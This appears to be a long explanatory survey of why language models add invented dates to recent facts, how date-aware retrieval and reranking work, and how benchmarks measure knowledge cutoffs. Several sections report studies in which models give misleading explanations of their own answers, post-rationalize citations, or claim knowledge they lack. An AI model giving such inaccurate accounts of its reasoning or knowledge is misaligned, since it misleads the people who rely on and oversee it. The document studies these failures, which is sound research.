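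The ordinary Gemini app found good links, perhaps because it searched the web and the coding agent didn't. In that case, the agent was writing addresses from memory, and it had never learned real ones for recent events. This explanation is simpler than the user's suspicion that Google had trained the coding model differently from the app.

No published study seems to have measured how often models invent dates for facts they have just read. Research on related errors provides evidence for at least five plausible causes.

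### Sentences about appointments usually contain a date

Text about a new agency head nearly always includes a start date. Once a model has written "B has headed the agency since", the sentence needs a date, whether or not the model has one. If this pattern is the cause, invented dates should appear even when the user asks only for a name. Their precision should also match the style of the text, with a full date in a passage written like a news report and only a year in one written like an encyclopedia entry.

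Models often get a fact right but not its date. In *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked eight models about current facts, such as who is the monarch of Sweden, and told them to state the dates they relied on. On questions based on Wikipedia, the models gave the right answer 56.9% of the time on average, but gave both the right answer and the right date only 35.2% of the time. So about 38% of the correct answers came with a wrong or missing date. Requiring the right date lowered accuracy by 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 36.5 for Google's Gemma 2 27B.

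Models still made mistakes with dates when they were given the correct ones. In another test, Kim, Wang and colleagues gave the models database rows containing the facts and dates they needed, mixed with irrelevant rows. On questions with a single correct answer, the models averaged 58.0% when scored on the answer alone and 40.6% when scored on the answer and dates together. Many of these questions were harder because they asked about terms that began before one date and ended after another.

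In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) asked six models to date events from Wikipedia. Scores were 27% to 75% lower when the models had to give the exact day instead of just the year. The study also reversed questions, changing "Who was the American president in 2012?" to "When was Obama president of the USA?" The models failed the reversed version of roughly half to two thirds of the questions they had answered correctly in their original form.

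These studies show that older models get dates wrong when asked for them, but they don't show how often models add dates without being asked.

A similar habit could lead models to invent stories that connect an old fact to a new one. Reports of a new appointment usually explain why the previous person left, and "A retired" is a common reason. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of how to detect made-up statements, includes instructions for writing texts that provoke them. One method is to put two related events side by side without saying either caused the other, because a model writing a summary is likely to add a cause. These instructions reflect what the researchers expected, which is weaker evidence than a measured rate.

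### The default year fills the gap

When its prompt contains no date, a model tends to give one particular year as the present. If it also uses this default year to complete other dates, it should turn "1 March" in a passage into 1 March of that year. Its invented dates should then cluster in that year, and move when the system prompt gives a different one.

This explanation predicts errors like the one in the AI Overviews answer, which gave the correct day and month but a year that was one too low. The answer is weak evidence, though, because old search results could have caused the same error and Google has published no analysis. No study has tested whether a model's default year turns up in its dates for other events.

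The default year also can't explain why a model adds a date at all. It could only determine which year the model writes once it has started a date.

### Training rewards complete answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models make things up because training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, much as exams do for students who don't know the answer. OpenAI's summary of the work, which has the same title, reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong dates when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday.

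Reinforcement learning experiments support the general argument. *KARL* (2026) reports that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else improved accuracy but stopped the model from ever declining to answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) similarly argues that models learning to search the web never learn when to decline from a simple right-or-wrong reward.

Changing the reward can change the behavior. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for answering "I don't know" to multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3 for that answer, Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B used it 41% of the time, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. It also gave fewer correct answers. The same reward made a smaller model, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B, answer "I don't know" to everything. The method didn't work for open-ended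 questions, because the models gave that answer too rarely to learn that it was rewarded.

Models have trouble declining questions about time even when they have a relevant text. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. It named Pierre Fabre, although that marriage had ended in 1965, according to the study. They then trained small models using reinforcement learning, with a reward for recognizing unanswerable questions. This improved recognition by 20% over supervised fine-tuning alone. Supervised fine-tuning made the models overconfident, and reinforcement learning carried a similar risk.

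All these studies score the whole answer. In the agency case, the model can give the correct name, so a grader that checks only for "B" would reward the answer whether or not it includes an invented date. This predicts that models invent details most often in the parts of an answer that graders ignore, and that checking dates would reduce the problem. Nobody has tested this on backstories.

### Fine-tuned models sometimes decline

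Some training has the opposite effect. In the test of recurring titles and offices by van Adrichem and colleagues, the fine-tuned OLMo 2 models often refused to answer, which the base models never did:

| Response | Base models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Current holder | 4% | 25% |
| Earlier holder | 81% | 16% |
| No valid holder named | 15% | 5% |
| Refusal | 0% | 54% |

The fine-tuned models invented fewer answers mainly because they answered less often. They answered 46% of the prompts, and about one in nine of those answers was invented, compared with about one in seven for the base models. Each column covers only 108 responses, so the fine-tuned models' 5% rate of invented answers is about five responses.

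The comparison also isn't entirely fair to the base models. They got unfinished sentences instead of questions, and a sentence such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of" is hard to complete with a refusal.

Van Adrichem and colleagues counted wrong names as inventions, such as a person who never won the prize, but not invented dates, and they gave the models no page to read. A model that would refuse to name the agency's latest head from memory might still add an invented date after finding B's name in a biography, since it can now answer most of the question. Still, the results show that fine-tuning doesn't always make a model guess, so the developer's choice of example answers matters.

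### The model has no record of when it learned something

A model's weights don't contain a list of when it learned each fact. Training may leave some trace of the order, but not a date the model can look up. When a user asks, "When did you learn that A was the head?", the model has to build its answer from general information about language models. Its accounts of learning should therefore be much the same for every fact, whether the fact appeared early in training, late or not at all.

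No study covered here has tested this prediction on facts in a model's weights. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) offers a partial analogy from the written notes that some AI agents keep between conversations. In one test, an early remark described Alice as an administrator, but her access was later reduced. When the conversation never mentioned the reduction, two memory products kept the old remark as a plain fact with no sign of its age. An agent granted 69% of the requests Alice no longer had permission to make when using one product, and 75% when using the other. When the conversation did mention the reduction, it granted none. A developer could fix written notes by adding a date to each, which isn't possible with weights.

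A missing record is a poor explanation for B, though, because the biography that supplied B's name is still in the conversation when the model answers. If the model attributes the name to a training update instead, the cause must be something else, such as imitation of the many answers in which a chatbot mentions its training data.

### The explanation comes after the answer

A model writes its answer first and usually explains it afterwards, with the answer already in its context. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the explanation is a separate computation, which could build a plausible story from the answer alone without using the process that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further, arguing that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. If these arguments are right, a model should explain a wrong answer as readily as a right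 one, even when someone else has substituted the wrong answer for the model's own.

Citations provide the most direct evidence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call a citation correct if its source supports the statement, and faithful if the model also used that source to produce the statement. A model that already knows the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree, which the researchers call post-rationalization.

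Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested for it in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. A model answered a question from five passages and cited one of them. They then copied four words of its answer to the end of a passage it had not cited and asked the question again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

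The citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues had reported up to 57%, but for a different model and only when the copied words appeared in the new answer. Khan and Bhuyan found that those words reappear in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody has copied them, so the higher figure isn't comparable.

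The test also has a weakness, because the added words put part of the claim in the altered passage. A model that read the passage carefully might therefore have some basis for citing it. That basis is weak when another passage supports the whole claim, but a moved citation still doesn't always prove that the original citation was unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan also compared the model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the model's, though one agent's moved slightly more often. The study could have detected a change of about seven percentage points. So rewarding correct answers neither caused most of the problem in these models nor fixed it.

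In the agency case, a citation could make an invented date look well supported. A model might write "B has headed the agency since January 2026" and link to the biography, which supports the name but doesn't mention January. A user who opens the page and sees B's name may not notice that the date is missing.

Models' explanations of their answers can help predict how they will respond to similar questions, but some are badly misleading. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had one model predict how another would respond to altered versions of a question, with and without the second model's explanation of its first answer. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But in a dilemma about whether a car should swerve, one model's choice changed when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, contrary to its own explanation. Claude Opus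 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) explores whether models can learn to describe their internal workings accurately. Even if they can, this may not improve their stories about how they learned a fact. A model could become good at explaining why it chose to swerve and still have no information about when it first read about an agency.

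### A test that would separate the causes

The simplest test would give a model many passages about new officeholders and vary only which dates it can see. There would be passages with and without the appointment date, and in each group, half the system prompts would include today's date. The user would ask only who holds the post, so the model would be adding any date in its answer without being asked.

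*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) gave models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page and changed only the dates on which someone had supposedly collected each version. Those dates don't show which version is newer, yet swapping them lowered the share of correct answers by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open models. The drop was 92 to 96 points for invented records, which the models could not have remembered.

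The proposed test should use both real and invented offices. Real offices that changed hands after the model's cutoff are needed to test whether it makes up a story connecting one holder to the next, because it must already know the previous holder. Invented offices ensure that it can't know the date from training.

The score would be the unsupported-date rate:

number of answers with an unsupported date ÷ number of answers

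A date in the prompt would count as support for "as of 10 October 2026" but not for "since October 2026". The researchers should also record which year the model invents, because the causes differ most on that point:

| Main cause | No date supplied | Date in the prompt only | Date in the passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits of language | Many invented dates, in various plausible years | About as many | Few, because the model can copy the real date |
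| Default year | Invented dates cluster in the default year | They move to the prompt's year | Few |
| Rewards for complete answers | Many invented dates | About as many | Few |

Suppose a model invents 70 dates across 200 undated passages, 60 of them in 2025. When the prompt gives the date as 10 October 2026, it invents 72, 61 of them in 2026. The rate hardly changes, from 35% to 36%, but most of the dates now match the prompt's year. This would suggest that the model's default year determines which date it writes, and that something else makes it write one.

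Language habits and rewards for complete answers would produce the same results in the table, so telling them apart requires testing different models. If language habits are enough, a base model should also invent dates. If rewards are responsible, the rate of invented dates should rise during reinforcement learning and fall when the grader penalizes unsupported dates. The OLMo 2 models that van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned on shifted years could be used to check the default year. The one that gives the current year as 2041 should also place appointments in 2041.

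To test a model's stories about how it learned a fact, the researchers would need to follow up by asking, "How do you know?" They could ask this about facts from the passage and facts from training, then compare the replies with the true source. In some conversations, they could first replace the name in the model's answer with a different one. If the model explains the replacement just as confidently, it is probably making up an explanation to fit the answer.

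The passages should sometimes also carry a collection date, because a model might mistake the day a search tool saved a page for the day B took office. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, most of the effect remained after the open models were told to ignore collection dates. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were much less sensitive to collection dates, so results from small open models may overstate how often leading models invent dates.

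## Retrieval that takes account of document dates

A search tool determines what the model reads, so it can supply an outdated name. In the agency case, the tool found the newspaper profile of B. It could as easily have found one of the many older pages that name A, and a model that relies on its search results would have repeated the wrong name. Search tools that use dates can make this less likely, but simply favoring recent pages causes other errors.

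### What a search tool does with dates

Many retrieval systems compare texts by meaning. An embedding model turns the question and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers), and the system scores how closely the vectors point in the same direction. This score reflects little about time. For example, "A heads the agency" and "B heads the agency" are about equally similar to the question "Who heads the agency?", and *TEMPS* (2026) notes that two sentences can score as highly similar even when they describe incompatible times.

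A tool that takes account of time has five jobs:

1. It finds each document's publication date and the dates of the events it describes.
2. It works out what time the question is about. "Who heads the agency?" means 10 October 2026, the day the user asks. "Who headed the agency in June 2024?" means that month.
3. It may filter out documents whose dates rule them out.
4. It ranks the remaining documents by how similar they are to the question and how well their dates fit.
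5. It gives the model the best few passages, along with their dates and today's date.

Large systems usually rank documents in two stages. A fast search picks perhaps 50 or 100 candidates, then a slower program called a reranker puts them in order.

### Adding a reward for recent pages

The simplest way to use dates in ranking is to add a term that shrinks as a page ages:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 2^(−age in months / 12)

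The second term is 0.3 for a page published today and halves every 12 months. In *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, Grofsky (2025) tested a formula of this kind on computer security records, with the same default weights but a half-life of 14 days.

Suppose on 10 October the tool finds three pages about the agency. The first is a profile of A from October 2022. The second is a notice from the agency, published on 10 April 2026, which gives 1 March as the day B took office. The third is a news article about the agency's budget, published on 10 September 2026, but the writer copied A's name from an old page.

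| Page | Name | Similarity | Age in months | Recency term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old profile | A | 0.90 | 48 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Appointment notice | B | 0.80 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Recent article | A | 0.85 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

Ranking by similarity alone would put the old profile first. The formula moves it to last place, as intended, but puts the recent article, which gives the outdated name, first. This happens because the formula uses the age of the page, and a new page can repeat an old fact. Changing the weights or the half-life can't fix this, because the article is both newer than the notice and more similar to the question.

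Even when the newest page is right, the formula may not find it. Grofsky tested it on 4,500 entries from a public catalog of software flaws, with five questions such as which SQL injection flaws were the latest. Ranking by similarity alone never put the newest relevant entry in the top ten. The formula did so for two questions with the default weights, and for three when recency made up 70% of the score. The share of top-ten entries that were on topic fell from 84% with similarity alone to 76% with the default weights and 68% with the higher recency weight.

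For four of the five questions, the newest relevant entry wasn't among the 50 most similar. A reranker that received only those 50 could not have recovered it, however well it handled dates. Five questions are too few to estimate how often this happens, but any two-stage system can miss the newest entry this way.

The best settings also depend on the collection. On a log of about 850,000 computer logins, the default formula failed on both test questions but succeeded with a half-life of three days and a recency weight of 70%. Grofsky also measured age from the newest document in the collection. This makes results repeatable, but the newest document has an age of zero even if nobody has updated the collection for a year.

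A much larger test found a similar drawback. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to build 96,124 questions whose answers had changed, then put old and new versions of the articles in one search engine. When the search ignored dates, the top five results included a document with the current answer for 87% of questions and one with an outdated answer for 88%. Penalizing older documents cut the outdated share to 50%, but it also cut the current share to 70%, presumably because newer pages that didn't contain the answer took the place of some that did.

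### Recording when each claim holds

The agency example needs a different kind of date. The tool can store each claim with its period of validity, the time during which the claim is true:

| Claim | From | Until | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heads the agency | 2021 | 28 February 2026 | Old profile, recent article |
| B heads the agency | 1 March 2026 | Open | Appointment notice |

The notice gives both B's start date and the end of A's term, since the agency has only one head. Instead of the page's age, the tool can now use the gap between the date in the question and the period the claim covers. The gap is zero if the date falls within that period, and otherwise it is the time between the date and the period's start or end, whichever is closer.

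*TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to laws and regulations, where a new version often changes one clause and leaves the rest as it was. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) uses a similar rule in which the question covers a period and each document has a single date. Documents dated within the period receive no penalty, and the time score of those outside it decays exponentially.

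A's term ended about 7.4 months before the user's question. With the same weights and half-life as before, both pages naming A now get a time term of 0.20, and the notice gets the full 0.30. The scores are 0.86 for the notice, 0.83 for the old profile and 0.79 for the recent article. The notice, which names B, ranks first by only 0.03 because high similarity can almost make up for an expired claim.

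Multiplying the two parts prevents this, because a document with a time score near zero then ranks low, however similar it is to the question. *Q-TIE* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds the logarithm of the time score to the similarity, which amounts to multiplying two probabilities. In the agency example, multiplying with equal weights gives scores of 0.80 for the notice, 0.47 for the old profile and 0.42 for the recent article. In the paper's tests, multiplying put a correct document first for up to 62.9% of questions, compared with at most 49.2% for a weighted sum.

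Finding the periods is the hard part, because the recent article doesn't give the start or end date of A's term. If a document lacks such dates, Nam and colleagues use the date it entered the database. In the agency example, the article would then count as evidence about 10 September, one month before the question. Its score under the first formula would return to 0.88, slightly above the notice's 0.86.

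The tool therefore has to compare the pages and detect that the article repeats a claim the notice made outdated.

Temporal knowledge graphs are designed for this kind of comparison. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a "headed by" link from the agency to B, and a temporal one adds dates to the links. *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (2025) presents a system that stores the same fact at different times as separate links. When new documents arrive, the system merges their facts into the graph and writes new summaries only for the affected periods.

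*T-GRAG* (2025) criticizes earlier graph systems for adding new information to old without considering how facts change. Its system breaks questions down by time before searching, then extracts the valid source text for the model to read.

A graph can also be wrong when a fact changes back. If A had returned to the job in August 2026, the September article would be right, and a tool that filed it under A's earlier term would hide A's return. The tool could avoid adding a new term based only on a passing mention, but run another search when the mention is dated after the recorded term ended.

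### Questions about the past

Preferring recent pages is wrong if the user asks who headed the agency on 1 June 2024. The recency formula doesn't use the date in the question, so if the similarities stay the same, it still ranks the notice about B above the old profile of A. With periods of validity, the old profile scores 0.93 and the recent article 0.90, while the notice drops to 0.65 because B's term began 21 months after that date.

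The tool first has to extract a period from the question, and the period can be worded in many ways. Kim and colleagues trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) to turn each question into a start month and an end month. "Before 2019", for example, has no start and ends in January 2019. They built a set of 2,300 questions covering all 13 ways two periods can relate, such as one containing or overlapping the other, and kept a fifth of them for testing.

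The small model found the right start for 95.7% of test questions and the right end for 93.0%. Google's much larger Gemma 3 27B scored 85.6% and 87.9% with only a few examples in its prompt. The small model had trained on questions from the same set, which probably explains much of its lead.

On a separate benchmark of questions about Wikipedia topics, Kim and colleagues compared their system with TempRALM, an earlier reranker that favors recent documents. TempRALM put a correct document first for 43.5% of questions containing "by" and a date, but only 6.1% of those containing "since". The results of Kim and colleagues' system varied much less across question types. On the harder questions, it raised the share of questions with a correct document in first place from 56% to 79% with one first-stage search method and from 60% to 84% with another.

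The answers improved less than the search results did. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 45% when it answered questions from documents retrieved by the new system, compared with 33% and 39% with the two ordinary search methods. A model can still misread a document that the tool correctly ranks first.

For questions about the past, Grofsky removes every document dated after the day in question. This works for questions about what people knew on that day, but it can fail on questions about what was true. If the user asks who headed the agency on 1 April 2026, the filter removes the notice, which appeared nine days later, and the best remaining page names A, even though B had already been in the job for a month.

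Answering a question about the present sometimes requires an old document. In one example from Nam and colleagues, students who enrolled before 2021 still follow the old graduation rules. If a student who enrolled in 2020 asks whether a thesis is required, the latest general rule may give the wrong answer.

Nam and colleagues built a benchmark of 12,000 Korean questions about such cases, covering law, university rules, company policy and terms of service. Their system improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 28.6%. But the task remained difficult. When keyword search was the first stage, a correct document reached the top ten for 34.0% of the university questions, up from 31.6%. Language models wrote the documents and the questions, so real regulations could be harder to search, especially if they don't state clearly when each clause applies.

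### Missing, false and refreshed dates

A filter is only as good as its dates. Nam and colleagues compared several ways of using dates on their benchmark and scored the top five results, with 1 as a perfect ranking. All the rows below except the one for GPT-4o mini use keyword search as the first stage:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ignore dates | 0.209 |
| Remove documents using rules about their effective dates | 0.168 |
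| Ask GPT-4o mini to rerank using text and dates | 0.195 |
| Rank by similarity and gap in time | 0.282 |
| Filter using the true dates | 0.332 |

Filtering by date was the best method when the tool had the true dates, which a real service wouldn't have. When the tool had to infer dates using rules, filtering was worse than ignoring dates. A filter that misreads a date excludes the document entirely, whereas a ranking mistake may only move it down a few places.

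Many real documents have no reliable date. To simulate this, Kim and colleagues replaced the true dates in their Wikipedia benchmark with estimates based on dates mentioned in the text. With these estimates, their system ranked a correct document first on 80% of the easier questions, while the best of the other rerankers that use time did so on 64%. With the true dates, their system reached 88% or 94%, depending on the first-stage search.

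A tool can also misinterpret a date, as the models in Oh and colleagues' experiment did with collection dates. Small edits to web pages can cause similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that most page updates are minor, such as a corrected typo, but still reset the "last updated" date. A profile of A from 2022 could therefore be dated September 2026. Some website owners reset the date deliberately to rank higher in search results.

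A tool that saves successive copies of a page can compare them to see when a particular sentence changed, much as Ouyang and colleagues did to build their questions. The date of the last change to the sentence naming A is a better clue to that sentence's age than the date of the last change to the page. It doesn't prove when A held the job, because a page can remain wrong for years without anyone editing it.

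### Why rerankers can favor both old text and new dates

One study found that rerankers prefer outdated passages, which seems to contradict another study's finding that they prefer any passage with a recent date.

*FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 rerankers on questions about facts that had changed, such as who coaches a football club. Each question came with 51 dated Wikipedia passages, only one of which supported the current answer. Of the wrong passages that a reranker placed above the right one, 84% to 98% were outdated. The rest were up to date but didn't contain the answer.

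That range doesn't show how strongly rerankers prefer old text, because even a random ranking would produce a high figure if most of the 50 wrong passages were outdated. The overall scores are more informative and show that the task was difficult for every reranker.

Qwen3-Reranker-8B scored highest on questions that explicitly asked for the latest fact, with 66 out of 100. It scored 59 when only the present tense indicated that the user wanted the current fact. GPT-4o put the right passage in the top five for 99% of the explicit questions but scored only 49.5, about the score for always ranking that passage second.

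Fang and colleagues tested how dates alone affect the way language models rank passages. They had seven models rank 100 passages for each of 129 questions, then added false publication dates to the passages, changing nothing else. The top passage got a date in 1926, the next one a date in 1927, and so on up to 2025 for the last. The models then ranked the passages again.

The average date of the top ten passages moved forward with every model, by 0.8 years for Qwen 2.5 72B on one set of questions and 4.8 years for Llama 3 8B on another. One passage moved 95 places in the ranking. In a second test, the models chose between two passages that people had judged equally relevant. Fang and colleagues then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025. Qwen 2.5 72B reversed 9% of its choices and Llama 3 8B reversed 25%.

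Both tests probably overstate the preference for recent dates. In the first test, the passages initially in the top ten had the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of them would make the top ten newer on average, even if the model ignored the dates. In the second test, any instability in the model's choices would also count as a preference for the newer date. Repeating both tests with the same date on every passage would show how much of the effect comes from instability.

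The studies are still compatible. The dates in Fang and colleagues' study were unrelated to the content, so a small preference for recent dates was enough to change close decisions. In the other study, an outdated passage could contain a detailed answer, which such a preference might not outweigh. A reranker could give dates roughly the same modest weight for every question, which would be too much for a question about the boiling point of water and too little for one about the head of an agency.

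An and colleagues also compared ways of making a reranker respond more to dates. For facts that don't change, they used ordinary search questions and gave the passages random dates. The scores are out of 100:

| Method | Facts that change | Facts that don't change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B with its usual instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM, which adds a time score | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B with an instruction chosen for changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |

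TempRALM did much better on changing facts but much worse on stable ones, where it ranked passages higher because of irrelevant dates. An and colleagues found the better instruction using a program that repeatedly rewrote instructions in response to ranking errors and combined those with different strengths. The result suggests that the reranker could already use dates selectively when the instruction made clear when to do so.

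### When the model reads outdated and current passages together

No ranking method removes every outdated passage, so the model often has to choose between old and new ones. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well three models from 2024 make this choice. They gave the models the current date and the date each passage was last changed, and told them to prefer the most current information.

Each model first received one passage with the current answer and six on similar subjects that didn't help. Ouyang and colleagues then replaced one of the six with an outdated passage:

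| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 70.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.9% | 4.6% | 54.3% | 20.9% |

In the remaining cases, the models said they didn't know. Adding one outdated passage at least tripled the share of wrong answers for every model, even though a passage with the current answer was also present and both were dated. When the search found only outdated passages, the models often gave confident wrong answers. They expressed uncertainty more often when it found nothing useful.

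The order of the passages also affected accuracy, and the best order depended on the model. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions correctly when the newer passage came first and 75% when it came last. Qwen 2.5 7B did better when the newer passage came last (70%) than when it came first (42%). Developers therefore can't rely on putting the newest passage first without testing it on their model.

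Newer models may handle these conflicts better. The test also used old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles, which are more alike than most conflicting pages on the web. Their similarity could make them easier to confuse, but because both come from Wikipedia, the model doesn't have to assess which website is more reliable.

Ouyang and colleagues separately tested whether the models could tell which information was current and which was outdated. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of the questions correctly when it judged both correctly, but when it misjudged both, it answered 25% correctly and 73% wrongly. This large gap suggests that recognizing outdated information is a major part of the problem, although some questions may be easier both to judge and to answer.

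A tool that has worked out when each fact was valid could give the model those dates. In the agency case, it could supply "B, head since 1 March 2026, according to the agency's notice of 10 April 2026" and "A, head until 28 February 2026". The model would no longer have to infer from publication dates which name is current, though it could still reject a correctly dated passage as fiction.

### Training a model to prefer the updated record

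Developers can also train the model that reads the passages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-War within A Decade*, did this for software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. Each flaw has a numbered record in a public catalog, and the record may change as experts learn more. Zhou and colleagues collected versions of more than a thousand records from before and after a change.

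They first improved the search. Their system tries to keep the text of each record together, labels it with the catalog number and combines keyword search with similarity, giving keywords three quarters of the weight. They then trained two small models on pairs of old and new descriptions, so that the models would prefer the new one. The scores for correct answers run from 0 to 1:

| Method | Model | Correctness |
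|---|---|---|
| No search | GPT-4o mini | 0.32 |
| Basic search | GPT-4o mini | 0.28 |
| Training without search | Llama 3 8B | 0.26 |
| Training without search | Mistral 8B | 0.24 |
| Improved search | GPT-4o mini | 0.83 |
| Improved search and training | Llama 3 8B | 0.83 |
| Improved search and training | Mistral 8B | 0.88 |

Almost all of the gain came from the improved search. Training alone didn't help, and the extra gain from adding it to search is hard to judge because search alone was tested on different models. With training, the retrieved text also supported a larger share of statements (about 0.75 compared with 0.49), but this comparison has the same weakness.

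The study also provides less evidence about conflicts between old and new facts than its scores suggest. Basic search scored only 0.01 out of 1 for retrieving the information needed, so much of the improvement must have come from finding the right record at all. The questions included the catalog number, which makes an exact match possible. An agency head has no such number, so a search tool has to identify which pages describe the same post before it can determine which are out of date.

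## Tests of recency and of where a model's knowledge ends

A service that searches the web for every question wastes time on facts the model already has, and one that searches too rarely gives outdated answers. To decide when the service should search, a developer needs to know where the model's knowledge ends and whether the model can identify that point. Many tests exist for this, but they don't all measure the same thing.

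### What a test can measure

At the second agency, D replaced C on 1 March 2024, well before the model's training data end in December 2025. A test could use this change in at least four ways:

| What the test measures | Example | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the latest fact | Who heads the agency? | D |
| Placing a fact in time | Who headed it in June 2023? When did D take over? | C, and March 2024 |
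| Effective cutoff | Questions about hundreds of appointments, sorted by month | Accuracy stays high until late 2025 |
| The model's claims about its knowledge | Do you know who headed it in June 2025? | "Yes" only if the model can name D |

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. It may name D but fail to give the date when D started, or answer "I don't know" and then pick D from a list.

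### How FinDendro compares knowledge with claims

Analysts often test whether a model can forecast markets by asking it to "predict" past months, but this test is not valid if the model already knows what happened. Qian and colleagues therefore measured effective cutoffs and knowledge claims on the same facts.

The FinDendro benchmark has 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. They consist of 1,353 monthly figures such as inflation and unemployment, 540 month-end share prices and 333 outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The correct answer is the figure published at the time, even if statisticians later revised it.

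Each fact appears in four prompts. For US inflation in June 2023, which was 3.0%, the options are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%:

| Prompt | Request | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Give inflation in June 2023 | The four values |
| Recall | Recall the value from memory, or admit not knowing it | Each value twice, once as known and once as a guess |
| Predict | Predict inflation in June 2023 | Each value twice, once as a known outcome and once as a prediction |
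| Dated predict | The same, but assume that today is 31 May 2023 | The same eight options |

A model that picks 3.0% as a guess is therefore right about inflation while denying that it knows the figure.

Many figures barely change from month to month, so a model can often answer a question about the latest figure by repeating the previous one, without knowing the new one. When Qian and colleagues scored knowledge, they excluded the 47% of numerical facts for which this works. The June 2023 question remains because inflation in May was 4.0%, and the closest option to that, 3.4%, is wrong.

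The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months. Qian and colleagues therefore scored rises, cuts and unchanged months separately and averaged the three results, so that always answering "unchanged" would score only one third. This left 1,340 controlled facts, of which 1,007 have four options and 333 have three. Guessing would score

(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

To find where knowledge ends, they compared each model with its own record on older facts. If *B* is its accuracy for 2015 to 2020 and *C* is the score for guessing, the threshold is

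*C* + (*B* − *C*)/2

A model's knowledge ends in the last quarter for which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above this threshold. Suppose a model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020 was 0.67, which gives a threshold of 0.47. If its two-quarter averages during 2024 were 0.62, 0.55, 0.49 and 0.35, its knowledge would end in the third quarter. The model could still know some later facts, because at the threshold it has lost only half its advantage over guessing.

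Similarly, the boundary for claims is the last quarter in which the model claims knowledge at more than half its rate for 2015 to 2020.

### What the models knew and what they claimed

The claims in this table come from the recall prompt:

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct on disclaimed facts | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | September 2024 |
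| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5's 76% accuracy covers only the controlled facts, while its 38% claim rate covers all 2,226 questions. On the controlled facts alone, its claim rate is about 45%, so the gap between the two is smaller but still large.

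GPT-5's claims about what it knows are partly informative. It was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know, and it disclaimed knowledge of every controlled fact from after its knowledge boundary. But it also disclaimed 46% of the earlier facts, and it still got 75% of those disclaimed facts right. It scored 33% on facts from after the boundary, where it had to guess or extrapolate. If it would also have scored 33% by guessing on the earlier facts it disclaimed, it had usable knowledge of about 63% of them.

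Other models claimed too much. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to about chance after mid-2021, but it went on claiming knowledge for seven more quarters. Two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts and got 36% to 37% right. (Qian and colleagues also tested small models trained only on text from before a fixed date, which stayed near chance throughout.)

Asking a model to answer as of a past date changed how often it claimed knowledge much more than how often it was right. When the date was added to the predict prompt, GPT-5's claims of knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. GPT-4o and Llama followed the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge more often with the date, but its accuracy also barely changed.

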